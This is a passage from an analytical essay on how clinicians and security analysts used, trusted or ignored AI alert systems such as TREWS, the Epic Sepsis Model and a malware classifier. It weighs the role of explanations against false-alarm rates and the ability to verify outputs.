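Clinicians typically respond to 6% to 45% of the alerts from such systems, so 89% is unusually high. But the 89% includes evaluations in which the clinician decided that the patient did not have sepsis, so it shows that staff paid attention to TREWS but not that they agreed with it.

Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients whom the researchers later identified as having sepsis. In some of the other 29%, the patient may not have had sepsis yet. But clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient was younger or lacked the usual symptoms, and a second opinion could be most useful for those patients. They also dismissed more true alerts in the evening and at night. The system gave the same information at all hours, so a lack of explanation can't account for that difference.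 Henry and colleagues suspect that heavier workloads made it seem quicker to dismiss an alert than to complete the evaluation.

When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, patients got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than when they dismissed the alert or never evaluated it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, cites a related study in which the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours. Neither comparison proves that TREWS caused the improvement. Clinicians may respond fastest when a patient is easy to diagnose or the ward is well staffed, and patients in those situations might do better anyway.

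TREWS does explain its predictions to some extent, though people sometimes discuss it as if it did not. Its page lists the measurements the model uses and stars the most important ones. To choose them, the program replaces each value in turn with the average for all patients and measures how much the predicted risk changes. Because this simple form of feature attribution changes one value at a time, it can overlook two abnormal results when either alone would produce a high risk.

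Few clinicians seem to have studied the information about which measurements were important. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at one of the hospitals after at least six months of use. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the previous alert had. They didn't think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore the information about measurements.

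The clinicians trusted the system for other reasons. They had seen it used with different kinds of patients, and colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Some also wanted to know whether the patients in its validation study resembled their own. The clinicians could examine the patient themselves, and they believed this gave them information the model lacked. One emergency doctor said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see."

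The interviews are good evidence that people can use a model without understanding it in detail. They are weaker evidence that the stars made no difference, because no clinician tried the system without them. The 2021 study suggests that showing some context, to avoid a "black box" presentation, may have increased adoption. Both studies come from the system's developers, and the interviews covered only people who already used it.

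### Security analysts who left the explanation closed

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing an explanation in live work. It reports on 11 analysts at a large company who decided whether suspicious files were a threat. A model already labelled files such as PDFs as malicious or benign. The researchers added a chart, made with TreeSHAP, that ranked the ten features that most influenced the label, and recorded whether analysts opened it.

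Over 79 days the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them for further investigation. They opened an older explanation tool in two of the nine cases promoted before the new chart arrived, and opened the new chart in two of the eight promoted afterwards. Nobody opened the explanation in the only case where analysts disagreed with the model's label. This is a single case, but it doesn't fit the idea that operators look for the model's reasons when they disagree with it.

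The analysts turned out to trust the model already, though the researchers had assumed they would be sceptical and want to know how it reached its label. The analysts also had several other sources of evidence and could inspect the file itself, so working out why one of many detection tools had raised an alert was an inefficient way to decide whether a file was dangerous.

The tool's design may also have put analysts off. The chart was inside a collapsible menu in a separate program, some analysts had missed the training session, and the display gave no confidence figure. Nyre-Yu and colleagues can't say whether analysts would have used a better chart on their main screen. Only one analyst answered the survey about trust, because the others were too busy, so the team couldn't compare trust with use.

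The chart interested a different group, the people who maintain the model. In interviews, three of them described looking for wrong predictions, deciding what the right answer was and adding suitable cases to the training data. They have a reason to ask why the model made a mistake, whereas an analyst with a queue of alerts mainly needs to know whether each file is dangerous.

### Why staff ignore a system

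Staff do reject AI systems, and some give opacity as a reason. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, includes complaints that the algorithms behind electronic warnings lack transparency. It also includes complaints about frequent false alarms, low precision and complexity, so a hospital that added explanations without reducing false alarms might see little change in acceptance.

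False alarms can matter a great deal, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. Many of its alerts told doctors what they already suspected, because the model had learned to recognise signs of that suspicion.

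According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, only 12% of the Epic model's alerts were correct in an independent test, or about seven false alarms for each true one. If a doctor needs five minutes to rule out a false alarm, staff would spend about 37 minutes checking false alarms for every patient the Epic model correctly flagged. With TREWS, they would spend about eight minutes, if clinicians' confirmations are a fair measure of its accuracy. Sepsis Watch would take 20 minutes, but mostly of a nurse's time. An explanation could shorten the checking, but only if it helped staff recognise false alarms quickly.

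The article comparing the Epic model with TREWS lists other differences, including their training data, what they predict, and support from the hospitals. It argues that a major factor was that the TREWS team designed the system with clinicians from the start. With so many differences, nobody can say how much any one of them contributed to the gap in use.

Arguments for explainable AI in security sometimes cite problems that explanations wouldn't solve. *Survey Perspective* (2025) describes analysts who face many irrelevant alerts, models that depend on old data, and tools that contradict one another, and concludes that analysts need explanations. Explanations might help an analyst choose between conflicting tools, but they wouldn't reduce the number of alerts or update the data.

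In none of these cases did staff clearly withdraw an otherwise accurate and convenient system because it gave no reasons. That doesn't prove that such cases are rare, because an opaque model that doctors reject during a trial never goes into service, and nobody publishes two years of figures on its alerts. A fairer test would give some wards an alert with explanations and others the same alert without them, then compare how often staff acted on it and how often they were right.

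### What can take the place of a reason

In each of these systems, operators have something other than an explanation to rely on. The table gives an assessment of what that is and where it is likely to fail.

| System | What can stand in for an explanation | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | A duty to obey, and training | The pilot sees another aircraft and trusts their own judgment instead |
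| Auto-GCAS | Known saves, and pilots' involvement in the design | The system is new and has no record |
| Sepsis Watch | Tests on local patients, and a nurse who reads the record | The record contains no sign of sepsis yet |
| TREWS | Examining the patient, experience and colleagues' advice | The alert comes before any symptoms |
| Security file classifier | Inspecting the file, and other detection tools | The file is well disguised and the tools disagree |

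Requiring pilots to obey TCAS makes sense because they have no time to debate and its logic has been tested for decades. Requiring doctors to obey a sepsis alert that is wrong most of the time would be a poor choice. Doctors and analysts rely more on checking the output, which lets them use a system that makes many errors but limits how far its output can go beyond what they can verify themselves.

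Clinicians would not readily act on a warning they could not confirm, so the TREWS developers made the system wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. This probably helped staff accept the system, but it also gave up some of the early warning that sepsis prediction was meant to provide. When Henry and colleagues asked clinicians in the interviews what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.
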